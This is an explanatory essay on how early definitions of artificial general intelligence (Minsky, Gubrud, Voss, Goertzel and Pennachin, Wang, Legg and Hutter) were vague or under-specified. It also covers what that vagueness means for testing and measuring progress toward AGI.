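# Vague definitions of artificial general intelligence and what they mean for measuring progress

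## What did the first definitions of artificial general intelligence require?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, usually a range comparable to a person's, whereas narrow AI does one task or a few. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that established the term, the AI researchers Pennachin and Goertzel listed chess playing, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as examples of narrow work, and granted that some narrow programs do it extremely well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. There is little agreement beyond this contrast. According to METR's *AGI*, an overview from a group that evaluates AI systems, the term now commonly means a system that matches or exceeds people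 across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary.

The word "general" comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be above average at arithmetic. Many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying ability, the g factor, which IQ tests try to measure. Looking back on the choice of name in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel counted the link with g among its strengths. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes two researchers who don't accept g. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks IQ tests reflect what a culture values at the time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because abilities interfere with each other.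 Young children's quick, flexible minds, for example, make them fast learners but poor long-term planners.

People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. The g factor rests on this pattern, which lets a psychologist give someone a few tests and make a fair guess about the rest. Even if g is real, calling a machine's intelligence "general" does not mean that its abilities are related in the same way. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, did not indicate any ability with language. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point about school and bar exams, telling Scientific American that a machine with a given score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can. To find out whether a machine is general, researchers therefore have to test it on many tasks, and they need a definition to decide which ones.

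A definition states what a property is, and a test is a procedure that gives evidence of it. For example, fever is a raised body temperature. A high thermometer reading is evidence of fever, but a child without a fever can produce one by holding the thermometer against a hot-water bottle. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, is a test. Most of the early statements about general machine intelligence are fairly short definitions.

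### Before the term existed

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine report on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky meant a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought it would take fifteen years, but he reported that none doubted such a machine would come.

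Minsky's sentence lists abilities but gives no way to measure them. Testing a machine against it requires five decisions. The first is which tasks count, since the five feats could be the whole requirement or a sample of some larger set. The second is whom to compare the machine with, which Minsky does specify as the average human being. The third is how well the machine must do, such as whether its joke has to be funny. The fourth is what time, tools and cost to allow, including whether the machine may take a week over the car or have someone else do the physical work. The fifth is the aggregation rule, which turns many results into one verdict. Depending on the rule, a machine that managed everything but the fight might fail outright or score four out of five. Any loose definition raises the same five questions. In the 1970s, the gaps in Minsky's definition caused no practical problems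 because no machine came close to meeting it.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward a scientific hypothesis about intelligence in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), published the following year. It concerned what they called physical symbol systems, which are machines that store patterns, combine them into larger expressions, and run processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. General-purpose computers are closely related to these systems. Newell and Simon proposed that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action". It is necessary in that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and sufficient in that any symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence.

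For their hypothesis, Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". They meant that in any real situation the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". The machine should therefore cope with as wide a range of situations as people do, but not necessarily as well. "Any real situation" covers every task, but the limits exclude some, and the definition doesn't specify how many. Newell and Simon didn't think this gap was serious, because they thought people could recognise intelligent action by its effects, whoever or whatever performs it.

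Phrases like "some limits" can be under-specified or vague. A statement is under-specified if it leaves out something needed to reach a verdict. "Anna is taller" is under-specified until someone adds whom she is taller than, and "within some limits" is under-specified until someone names the limits. A statement is vague if it has borderline cases that it does not settle. If Newell and Simon had written "about as fast as a person", they would have supplied a limit, but whether a machine that took one and a half times as long met it would still have been a matter of opinion. Adding the missing information fixes under-specification, but fixing vagueness requires drawing a line, which will always be a little arbitrary. Under-specification is worse for measurement because two careful examiners may fill in the missing information differently and end up measuring different things. If a definition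 is only vague, they measure the same thing and disagree only about cases near the line.

### Gubrud's definition, clause by clause

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in print in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. His main worry was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds things, including copies of itself. If assemblers can double their number in perhaps fifteen minutes, a country that starts arming one doubling later than its rival has half the rival's force, so each side has a strong reason to start arming first and to strike first. Gubrud thought that advanced AI would lead to much the same dilemmas even without assemblers. He argued that past arms races were slowed because human workers and soldiers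 get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, whereas a fully automated war machine would follow orders without delay.

He therefore had to explain which kind of AI would do this. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence", though METR omits "advanced" when quoting him. Such systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

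The clause on complexity and speed compares machinery rather than performance, and it doesn't name a unit for either. Complexity might mean the number of parts or the number of connections between them. Gubrud remarks a few lines later that the active elements of computers already passed signals a million times faster than neurons do, so on one reading of "speed" machines had surpassed the brain long before 1997. If speed instead means how long it takes to plan a battle, they were nowhere near it. Besides these under-specified terms, the clause contains a vague one, "rival", since nothing fixes how close a rival has to come. The clause also seems unnecessary to Gubrud's argument, because he allows that the systems need not be modelled on the brain and says that what matters is whether they can replace human brains at work. A machine much simpler than a brain that could still run the war economy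 would fail his definition but create exactly the danger he was writing about.

The clause "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" again lists capabilities without setting a level of skill for any of them. "General" suggests breadth but gives no measure of it, and the clause has no comparison group of its own, so the reader cannot tell whether a schoolchild's general knowledge would be enough. Cyc, a project of the period whose staff typed facts about the world into an enormous database by hand, is a borderline case. It held general knowledge and could draw inferences from it, but the clause leaves unclear whether knowledge entered by hand counts as acquired.

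The clause about industry and the military is the most important part of the definition, and the closest to something an examiner could use. It specifies the tasks as the phases of industrial and military operations that need human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He says the systems need not be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their application, so they would not need to tell jokes, as Minsky's machine must, or perhaps read Shakespeare. The clause also partly determines how to combine results across tasks. A system must handle "essentially any phase", so brilliance at logistics cannot make up for being useless in a mine, as it could if results were averaged. "Essentially any" is still vague in the ordinary way, because it sets no exact number of phases a system may fail.

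Gubrud's definition leaves other questions open. "Usable" sets no standard of performance, and an army might find a mediocre machine usable if it were cheap or if pilots were scarce. Cost therefore matters, but the definition sets no figure or condition for it. Gubrud says a little more about tools, though only in his commentary, where he imagines the machine with direct access to fast processors, databases and robotic workshops. The comparison group also changes without notice. The clause on complexity compares the machine with the human brain, while the clause on usability compares it with whoever would otherwise do the job, presumably a trained pilot or a competent mine manager.

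Gubrud's definition has two further, less obvious gaps. It refers to "AI systems" in the plural, and a hundred narrow programs, one for each phase, might together replace everybody. His clause on general knowledge suggests that he wanted each system to be broad, but the military consequences would be much the same either way. The tasks "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed" also change over time. Once a narrow program takes over some phase of production, that phase no longer needs a human and drops out of the requirement. The same machine could then fail the definition one year and satisfy it ten years later without having changed, because narrow software had taken over the jobs it was bad at.

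### A title for a book

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at first, and the people who later popularized it had not heard of it. Around 2001, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began editing a collection of papers on thinking machines under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people because, as he conceded, narrow AI is real too, so he asked friends for something better. In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he credits "Artificial General Intelligence" to Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He says the term lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he received. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, however, Goertzel cannot remember whether the suggestion came from Legg or from Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Voss told an interviewer for Intel that he coined the term in 2002 with two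 other people. According to Goertzel, the psychologists' g was part of both men's reasoning. "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but philosophers already used it for the thesis that a suitable program would really have a mind.

The name "artificial general intelligence" was meant to distinguish one kind of AI research from another. Mitchell described it to Scientific American as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on chess programs and similar projects. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone else in the field. The aim of setting this research apart is useful context for the definitions that came with the name.

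Voss had founded a company to build a general system, and he wrote *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) to explain what the company was building. He defines general intelligence as the domain-independent skills an entity needs to acquire a wide range of domain-specific knowledge. More briefly, he calls it "the ability to learn anything", with the qualification "in principle". The learning must be autonomous, goal-directed, and adaptive. He takes the existence of such an ability as given, citing the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, and declines to argue the point.

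Minsky and Gubrud described things a machine does, while Voss described what a machine can learn to do, so an examiner should look for different things. Voss insisted that a large stock of knowledge and skills is not the mark of general intelligence. Pei Wang, another contributor, takes a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that he still updates. He quotes a paper he wrote with Goertzel, which says that AGI need not solve every kind of problem but should have the potential to solve any, "given proper experience". They don't specify how much experience is proper. Voss also set the level far below Minsky's. His project aimed at roughly animal ability, with language and formal reasoning to follow later, and he placed generality on a continuum from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. A machine as adaptable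 as a dog would have been a major success for Voss but of little use for the military work Gubrud had in mind.

Voss is also the only early author who proposed tests along with his definition. He admitted that the field had no agreed definitions of low-level general intelligence, "let alone tests", and proposed three simulated tasks. In the first, the system watches video monitors and alarm panels. It learns what a normal scene looks like through exposure alone, learns minor disturbances from a few examples, and must raise the alarm at everything else. In the second, it moves an eye on spoken command and names at least a hundred different objects. In the third, it explores a maze and works out which things help and which hinder. Voss noted that programs had done all of this many times before. The result would be significant because one system did all three without any task-specific programming.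 Success is evidence of general intelligence only under that condition, so an examiner who saw the scores without knowing how the system achieved them would learn very little. Voss's tests therefore depend entirely on the conditions, which of the five open choices is the one that Minsky, Newell and Simon, and Gubrud barely addressed.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) admit that general intelligence is not a fully well-defined term, then say what they mean by AGI, "loosely speaking". An AGI system must have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", be able to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and be able to learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

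"Reasonable degree" is vague, but it is first of all under-specified, because the definition doesn't state what the degree should be reasonable for, such as running a household or a laboratory. Self-understanding is also a new requirement. Gubrud had explicitly waived anything the application did not need, and a factory controller may not need to understand itself at all. "A variety of" has the opposite problem from Gubrud's "essentially any", because it sets the minimum so low that two or three kinds of problem might be enough. A program that could beat anyone at chess, draughts and Go would arguably handle a variety of problems in a variety of contexts, though Goertzel and Pennachin give chess as an example of narrow AI. The clause about new problems excludes such a program, but somebody still has to decide what counts as new, since nearly every chess game reaches a position that nobody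 has seen before.

Their preface also deliberately drops the comparison with humans. Goertzel and Pennachin considered the label "Human-Level Intelligence" and rejected it because people's competence varies so much between kinds of task that no single human level would apply to machines of a quite different design. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Minsky's average human being. But even a rough comparison with people gives an examiner somewhere to start, and Goertzel and Pennachin replaced it with nothing that anyone could apply to an actual machine. They point instead to a mathematical characterisation of general intelligence by two of their contributors, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which they call a meaningful formalisation of the ultimate goal but not a practical guide to building anything.

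## Why were the requirements left so loose?

Goertzel and Pennachin knew that their definition was loose, and they left it that way because researchers were still discovering which concept of intelligence would suit the field best. They concede in their preface that general intelligence does not mean exactly the same thing to all researchers, but they hold that the term has "a clear qualitative meaning." As editors, they did not impose one concept on their contributors and asked only that each be clear about the concept behind their own work. Wang and Goertzel took much the same position five years later in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI. They treat the precise definition of the term as part of the field's subject matter and write that, in the meantime, researchers share "a strong common intuition" about what AGI is and how it differs from narrow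 AI.

Leaving the requirements loose was defensible, because scientists often start work on something before they can define it. Chemists recognised acids by their sour taste and their effect on the colour of plant dyes for about two hundred years before they could say what made a substance an acid. But those chemists agreed on a great many examples, and anyone with the right dye could test a new substance. The AGI researchers agreed that people had general intelligence and that Deep Blue did not, and they had little else to go on.

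The 2012 collection shows how far the common intuition reached. Four of its chapters discuss the goal of the research, and each describes it differently. Nick Cassimatis wants computer models of human intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato would give machines the intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people. Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck propose working up through levels of intelligence that include non-human ones, and they discuss the abilities of octopuses. Marcus Hutter starts from a mathematical ideal of rational behaviour. If a laboratory built a machine about as clever as an octopus, Adams and Burbeck could call it a big step towards AGI, while on Bringsjord and Licato's tests it would presumably score close to zero. The intuition was much clearer about what AGI was not than about what would count as getting closer to it. Wang and Goertzel more or less admit this. They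 find no consensus on the objective of the research, and say the field is held together by a shared attitude that AI is one problem and not a group of loosely related ones.

Goertzel and Pennachin also had a more technical reason not to worry about the loose requirements. Many definitions of intelligence describe a system that tries to maximise some quantity while it interacts with a changing environment. Hutter had described an idealised agent, AIXI, that could do this for whatever quantity a theorist chose, so for many mathematical purposes the quantity could be left unspecified. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Anyone who builds an actual machine has to decide what it should be good at with limited computing power, and anyone who tests it has to decide what to score.

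### A banner for people who disagreed

The name also distinguished a group that wanted to return to AI's original goal. Wang wrote in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this goal needed "a new brand". The group was small, with about forty researchers at its first workshop in 2006, according to Wang's online introduction. Goertzel and Pennachin complained that outsiders treated the subject like a search for a perpetual motion machine.

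AGI researchers disagreed about how to reach their goal. Some worked with logic, some with neural networks, some with simulated evolution, and some hoped to find intelligence by searching through possible programs. The 2007 book's editors cheerfully remarked that a good share of the contributors had to be significantly wrong, since their approaches contradicted each other.

The book's contributors also disagreed about intelligence itself. Wang, one of them, defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI has unlimited resources, so it is not intelligent by his definition. Goertzel and Pennachin instead defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, AIXI and a version of it that runs in limited time are the most intelligent programs in the book. They tried to accommodate Wang's view by adding a second notion,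 "efficient intelligence", meaning intelligence achieved with severely limited resources. A program that scores 500 on some computer IQ test but needs 5,000 machines would have more intelligence, but less efficient intelligence, than one that scores 100 on a single machine. Still, a definition of AGI strict enough to settle the disagreement would have excluded either Wang's work or Hutter's from the field.

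The editors wrote in their preface that they wanted a range of perspectives, including many they disagreed with, and that it was too early to choose between concepts of intelligence. They never wrote that they kept the definition loose to keep everybody in. The preface isn't evidence for one motive over the other, since they could have written it whether they feared losing allies or sincerely thought the choice was premature.

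Aguilera Briones (2026) gives a less innocent explanation in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, at least for the term's later use. He argues that "AGI" spread as a marketing and fundraising label faster than anyone gave it testable content. That may be true of the years in which large companies took up the term, but it fits the founders poorly. Goertzel and Voss both had companies that were trying to build such systems, so money must have mattered somewhat, but the subject had a reputation like that of perpetual motion, which made it an odd choice for advertising.

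### What psychology could lend

The founders took the word "general" from psychology, and they might have taken a definition too if psychologists had agreed on one. Besides the disputed g factor, Goertzel and Pennachin found Howard Gardner's theory, which splits intelligence into separate kinds such as linguistic, musical and spatial, and Robert Sternberg's, which distinguishes specific mental skills, the ability to learn from experience, and the ability to operate in a particular context. They concluded that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, apparently because evolution equipped them for social life and not for statistics. A machine as general as a person would therefore have to be good at some things and bad at others.

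But the lack of an agreed definition can't be the whole explanation, because psychologists had been giving people intelligence tests for about a century without one. Wang explains that psychologists use the concept mainly to study differences between people, so they can take for granted whatever all people share. Since people also start out with rather similar abilities, an IQ test indirectly measures how well they learn, which it does not do for a machine built to pass it. AGI researchers applying the concept to machines therefore needed to state assumptions that psychologists could leave unsaid.

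### Far from the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered another explanation. He told TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, that the differences between definitions "didn't matter much" when AGI was still very far off, but that the details become clearer as it gets closer. As a commercial example, he suggested that for practical purposes AGI is the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its contractual obligations to Microsoft.

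Bostrom is surely right that loose definitions did no harm while the goal was far away, since there were no borderline cases to settle. But this explains why nobody had to fix the definitions, not why people wrote them loosely. The people who wrote them often did not think the goal was far away, so they had good reason to define it precisely. In 1970, Minsky predicted it would take three to eight years. Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI work as an attempt to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard were five to ten years, although the most pessimistic ran to centuries.

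Bostrom's picture also assumes that all researchers are working towards the same goal, but Wang disagrees. Some try to copy the structure of the brain, some to make a machine that behaves like a person, some to solve hard practical problems, and some to find general principles of rational behaviour. They all start from human intelligence, but progress on one project need not be progress on the others, and the best method for one is usually a poor choice for the rest. If Wang is right, the definition matters a great deal at the beginning, when people are choosing their direction.

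### Carnap's four requirements

Wang grants much of what the founders said. He agrees that scientists often get good definitions only once a subject is mature, and he doesn't think anyone should stop work until the community agrees on one. But he argues that researchers cannot avoid having a definition, because anyone who claims to be doing AI has picked a goal, and that goal implies some idea of what intelligence is, even if the researcher has never examined it. Leaving the idea unexamined causes problems. People who mean different things by "AI" have little chance of agreeing on tests or milestones. Even within a single project, some design decisions may rest on one meaning and some on another, and if the meanings are incompatible, better engineering won't resolve the conflict.

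To choose a definition, Wang turns to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with "probability". In 1950 Carnap described a procedure he called explication, which replaces a loose everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. In one of his examples, people once called nearly any animal that lived in water a fish, including whales, and zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that leaves whales out. The new concept was better because zoologists could find many more general truths about the narrower group, not because they had discovered that whales were never fish in the old sense.

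Carnap set four requirements for the replacement concept, and Wang applies them to intelligence. It should be similar to the old concept, which Wang takes to mean that a definition must include ordinary people, must not rule out animals, machines or extraterrestrials in advance, and must exclude a program that merely sorts a list. It should be exact, which for Wang means stating when something counts as intelligent, without relying on equally unclear words like "mind" or "consciousness", and giving some guidance about degrees. It should be fruitful, so that someone building a system can tell which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Finally, it should be simple. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition does well on similarity, since people meet it and sorting programs don't, but badly on exactness, because "self-understanding" is at least as hard to define as intelligence.

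Meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet another. Wang says the final choice is something like a weighted sum with subjective weights, so two careful people can both follow Carnap and choose different definitions.

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for its tasks. By this he means that the system meets three conditions. It is finite, so it has to manage limited speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value as time passes. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts in advance what it may be told or asked to do. A doctor in an emergency ward works under all three. For Wang, adapting means using past experience to predict the future and allocate limited resources. A sensible adjustment to experience still counts as adaptive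 even if the future turns out to be quite different and the adjustment makes matters worse. Wang describes the true opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability". A sorting program is an example, since it has a perfect procedure and enough time to run it, and does the same thing every time.

Wang can make a good case on three of the four requirements. The definition meets the similarity requirement because people and animals plainly live under these conditions, while ordinary software does not. It is also simple, at one sentence long. He offers his own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), as evidence of fruitfulness, since its design follows from the definition. Because NARS may not have a ready-made procedure for each type of problem, it builds a solution to each individual problem from small, general steps of inference, as far as time allows. It treats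 the truth of a statement as the degree to which past evidence supports it. If it gets the same task twice, it may take a different route and reach a different answer, because its experience has changed in between.

Most of what NARS can do depends on its experience, so a newly built copy can solve almost nothing. It would fail any battery of tasks, but Wang would still count it as intelligent. He accepts that intelligence comes in degrees, with one system more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. But he doubts that a fixed set of problems can always test for this. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) adds that being able to compare things does not guarantee being able to measure them, since some pairs may not be comparable and there may be no natural unit.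 For example, it is unclear which of two systems is ahead if one learns from more kinds of information and the other adapts faster.

### What the commentators objected

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper. In one of them, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone questioned how exact Wang's definition was. He pointed out that "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only with the two and a half pages of explanation that follow it, and that "adapt to its environment" does not by itself require a system to have beliefs or tasks. This seems right, although a definition that needs two pages of explanation is still much more exact than one whose terms nobody explains. Stone's larger objection was to having a single definition at all. He favoured a "big tent" in which researchers work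 from many definitions or none, and he warned that people can use a narrow one to dictate what counts as AI. He also saw no need for a separate label such as AGI, because "AI" already covers broad and narrow work. Stone was openly arguing for keeping allies, although he was defending AI as a whole and not the AGI founders.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought Wang's definition did well on all four requirements but left out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short of knowledge or resources. A bee finding its way comes close, because it uses landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a running record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" copes badly when knowledge or resources are short but does something remarkable,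 like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed himself.

The expert is a stronger case than the composer, since someone who writes an original symphony has no ready-made procedure for it and is surely adapting to something. Wang can answer that his conditions apply to a system's overall situation, so a bee may have all it needs for navigation and still lack what it needs for other tasks. Crosby and Shevlin anticipated this answer and asked the reader to imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang would have to call such an expert unintelligent, as he does AIXI, and Goertzel and Pennachin had already found his verdict on AIXI unintuitive in 2007. Crosby and Shevlin proposed giving the difficulty of tasks, and success at them, a larger part in the definition. This would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage, but someone would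 then have to decide which tasks and how much success to require, which Wang had avoided.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport complained that Wang had defined only intelligence, ignoring the word "artificial", and had paid scant attention to psychologists such as Gardner and Sternberg. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) also doubted that a one-sentence definition would be enough, because some concepts have only family resemblances, meaning that their instances overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. He proposed defining AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. By cognition he means belief, emotion, language, learning, memory, planning and so on, which is another capability list. But Rapaport offers the list as a programme of work that includes making each item precise.

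Two other commentators proposed different one-sentence definitions. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, adopted the definition by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition does not require knowledge or time to be scarce. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept Wang's phrase and added a qualification.

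### Is intelligence an essentially contested concept?

All these commentators had read the same careful argument, yet each wanted something different. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that such disagreement is to be expected with certain concepts, which he called "essentially contested." "Democracy" is a standard example. People who understand the word still disagree endlessly about what deserves it, and more facts about a country's government would not end the argument, because calling a country democratic is partly a way of praising it.

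Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's marks in "intelligence". It is a term of praise, and it is internally complex, so people can agree on the ingredients but weigh them differently, as Wang does when he puts adaptation above success at tasks. It is also open to revision when new cases turn up. Playing chess well, for example, looked like a sure sign of intelligence until a narrow program beat the world champion. The rival parties also know that others use the word differently. Gallie further required the parties to recognise a common exemplar, an original case that they all claim to follow. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence meets this condition. The human mind is a plausible candidate, since every approach in the field takes inspiration from it.

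"Artificial general intelligence" fits less well. A few people coined the term around 2001 as a label for their research, and people who introduce a technical term can normally define it as they choose. There was also no existing artificial general intelligence to serve as an example. If the term is contested, that is probably because the meaning of "intelligence" is contested.

Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement. He seems right where the disagreement concerns values, such as whether a machine that solves hard problems but learns nothing new deserves the name. But much of the looseness in the founding definitions comes from leaving out details such as the comparison group or the time allowed. People who disagree about intelligence can still report those details, just as people who disagree about what democracy requires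 can still count how many adults in a country are allowed to vote.

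## What did Legg and Hutter find when they collected definitions of intelligence?

Shane Legg, one of the people Goertzel has credited with the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, listed 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The paper opens with the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts, but Legg and Hutter thought the pessimism this encourages was too strong. In their view, many of the definitions "say the same thing but in different words", so one definition for people, animals and machines ought to be possible. Wang, whose own definition is in the collection, thinks some of the definitions researchers use are incompatible.

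Legg and Hutter say that they gathered the definitions over several years and that a complete list would be impossible, but they don't explain where they searched or what would have excluded a definition. When an encyclopedia quoted a psychologist, they credited the psychologist, and because dictionaries copy from each other, they tried to find the original. They asked readers to email them any definitions they had missed. *Definitions of Intelligence*, the version they had posted on the web earlier, already had the same 71 definitions.

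All 71 entries in Legg and Hutter's collection define intelligence, most of them with people in mind, and only Voss's mentions AGI. Psychologists still cite Legg and Hutter for definitions of *artificial* intelligence, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) do in *Defining Intelligence*, although 53 of the entries do not come from AI researchers. The collection can help show whether people agree on what intelligence is, but not how much of it a machine would need to count as AGI or whom to compare the machine with.

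### What the entries look like

Many of the definitions are lists of capabilities. The best known is one that Legg and Hutter describe as a common statement signed by 52 experts, and that Microsoft researchers later used to assess the language model GPT-4. It defines intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes, for example, the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas ...".

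The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whom Voss had cited, drafted the definition herself, although the label suggests that 52 people worked it out together. She describes how in the reprint of *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994). In the autumn of 1994, during a public row over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ and class in America, she offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay. An editor turned it down but said he would consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if it arrived within two weeks. Gottfredson asked half a dozen leading researchers to check her draft, then faxed it to 131 academics, who could sign it but not change it. A hundred replied in time and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought it did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Four of the 48 disputed the idea of general intelligence itself.

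One author wrote the definition, and 52 people accepted it as part of a list of 25 items, most of them about IQ scores. Several items concerned average differences between racial groups, including a suggestion that genes might explain part of them. Mainstream scientists now reject that suggestion. People could have signed, or refused to sign, for reasons unrelated to the definition.

The list is also unfinished, since Gottfredson introduces it with "among other things". That did not matter much in the original statement, because the next item says that intelligence tests measure this capability well. The tests specify what the sentence leaves open, with particular tasks, usually a time limit, a scoring rule, and a comparison with other people, often of the same age. The collection quotes the sentence without the item about tests, so an AI researcher who takes the definition from there gets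 only the list.

Other entries define intelligence as adaptation. The *World Book Encyclopedia* has "the ability to adapt to the environment", and the psychologist Rudolf Pintner specifies adapting to relatively new situations. Others define it as learning, as in Walter Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" or the AI researcher Roger Schank's "getting better over time". Still others define it as success at goals. Sternberg's own entry, from a 2003 interview, defines intelligence as skill in "achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", such as good grades or a career in basketball.

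Legg and Hutter also include Edwin Boring's definition, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." This would settle all five open choices at once, because whoever wrote the test has already made them. But it merges the definition with the test. If a fever were simply a high thermometer reading, a child who held the thermometer against a hot-water bottle would have one. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, a review of the psychological research, call Boring's definition "empty and circular".

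Boring was more careful than this suggests. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 magazine article, he wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test", but called this a narrow definition that would serve as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also wished they had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He took the tests seriously because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. This may not be true of machines, so the definition is much less reliable for AI.

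### From the list to one sentence

Legg and Hutter pick out three common features in the definitions they collected. Intelligence is a property that an individual agent (anything that perceives and acts) has as it interacts with its environment. It is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combine these features into one summary: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

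They explain the steps in a longer companion paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which starts from ten definitions of human intelligence. All ten treat intelligence as something an individual shows when dealing with a situation or problem outside itself. The definitions also mention succeeding or "profiting", from which Legg and Hutter infer that there must be a goal, though not necessarily the same one for everyone. The emphasis on learning and adaptation implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. It must therefore cope with a range of possibilities that nobody could entirely foresee, which is where Legg and Hutter get the phrase "a wide range of environments".

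The middle step is the weakest. Only one of the ten definitions, Sternberg's, mentions goals. The word "profit" comes from Dearborn, but profiting by experience means learning from it, which a person can do without any particular aim. Legg and Hutter also chose the ten because they thought the definitions took "a similar perspective", so it isn't surprising that they found common features. They do invite readers to check their summary against the definitions.

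The summary leaves out reasoning, planning and everything else on the capability lists. Legg and Hutter explain that such abilities are causes of intelligence, because they allow people to achieve goals. Somebody who could not plan, for example, would fail in environments where other people succeed. Other abilities, including some that people lack, could have the same effect. Crosby and Shevlin's bee steers by the polarisation of light, which nobody would include in a list of human abilities, but on Legg and Hutter's definition, reaching its destination counts towards the bee's intelligence.

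This definition is attractive to anyone who has to test a machine, because they can check whether it succeeds in enough different environments without having to decide whether it really reasons or understands. But when a system fails, this measure alone doesn't show which ability it lacks.

The argument also makes disagreement hard to detect. Nearly any mental ability helps with some goal, so nearly any definition that names one will seem to agree with the summary "implicitly". A better check is to look for definitions that exclude something the summary includes. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, wanted to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". But on a literal reading of the summary, an industrious child is more intelligent than an equally clever lazy one, because the industrious child achieves more goals. Similarly, McCarthy's definition counts only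 the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Stronger arms would not make a robot more intelligent on McCarthy's definition, but they might on Legg and Hutter's.

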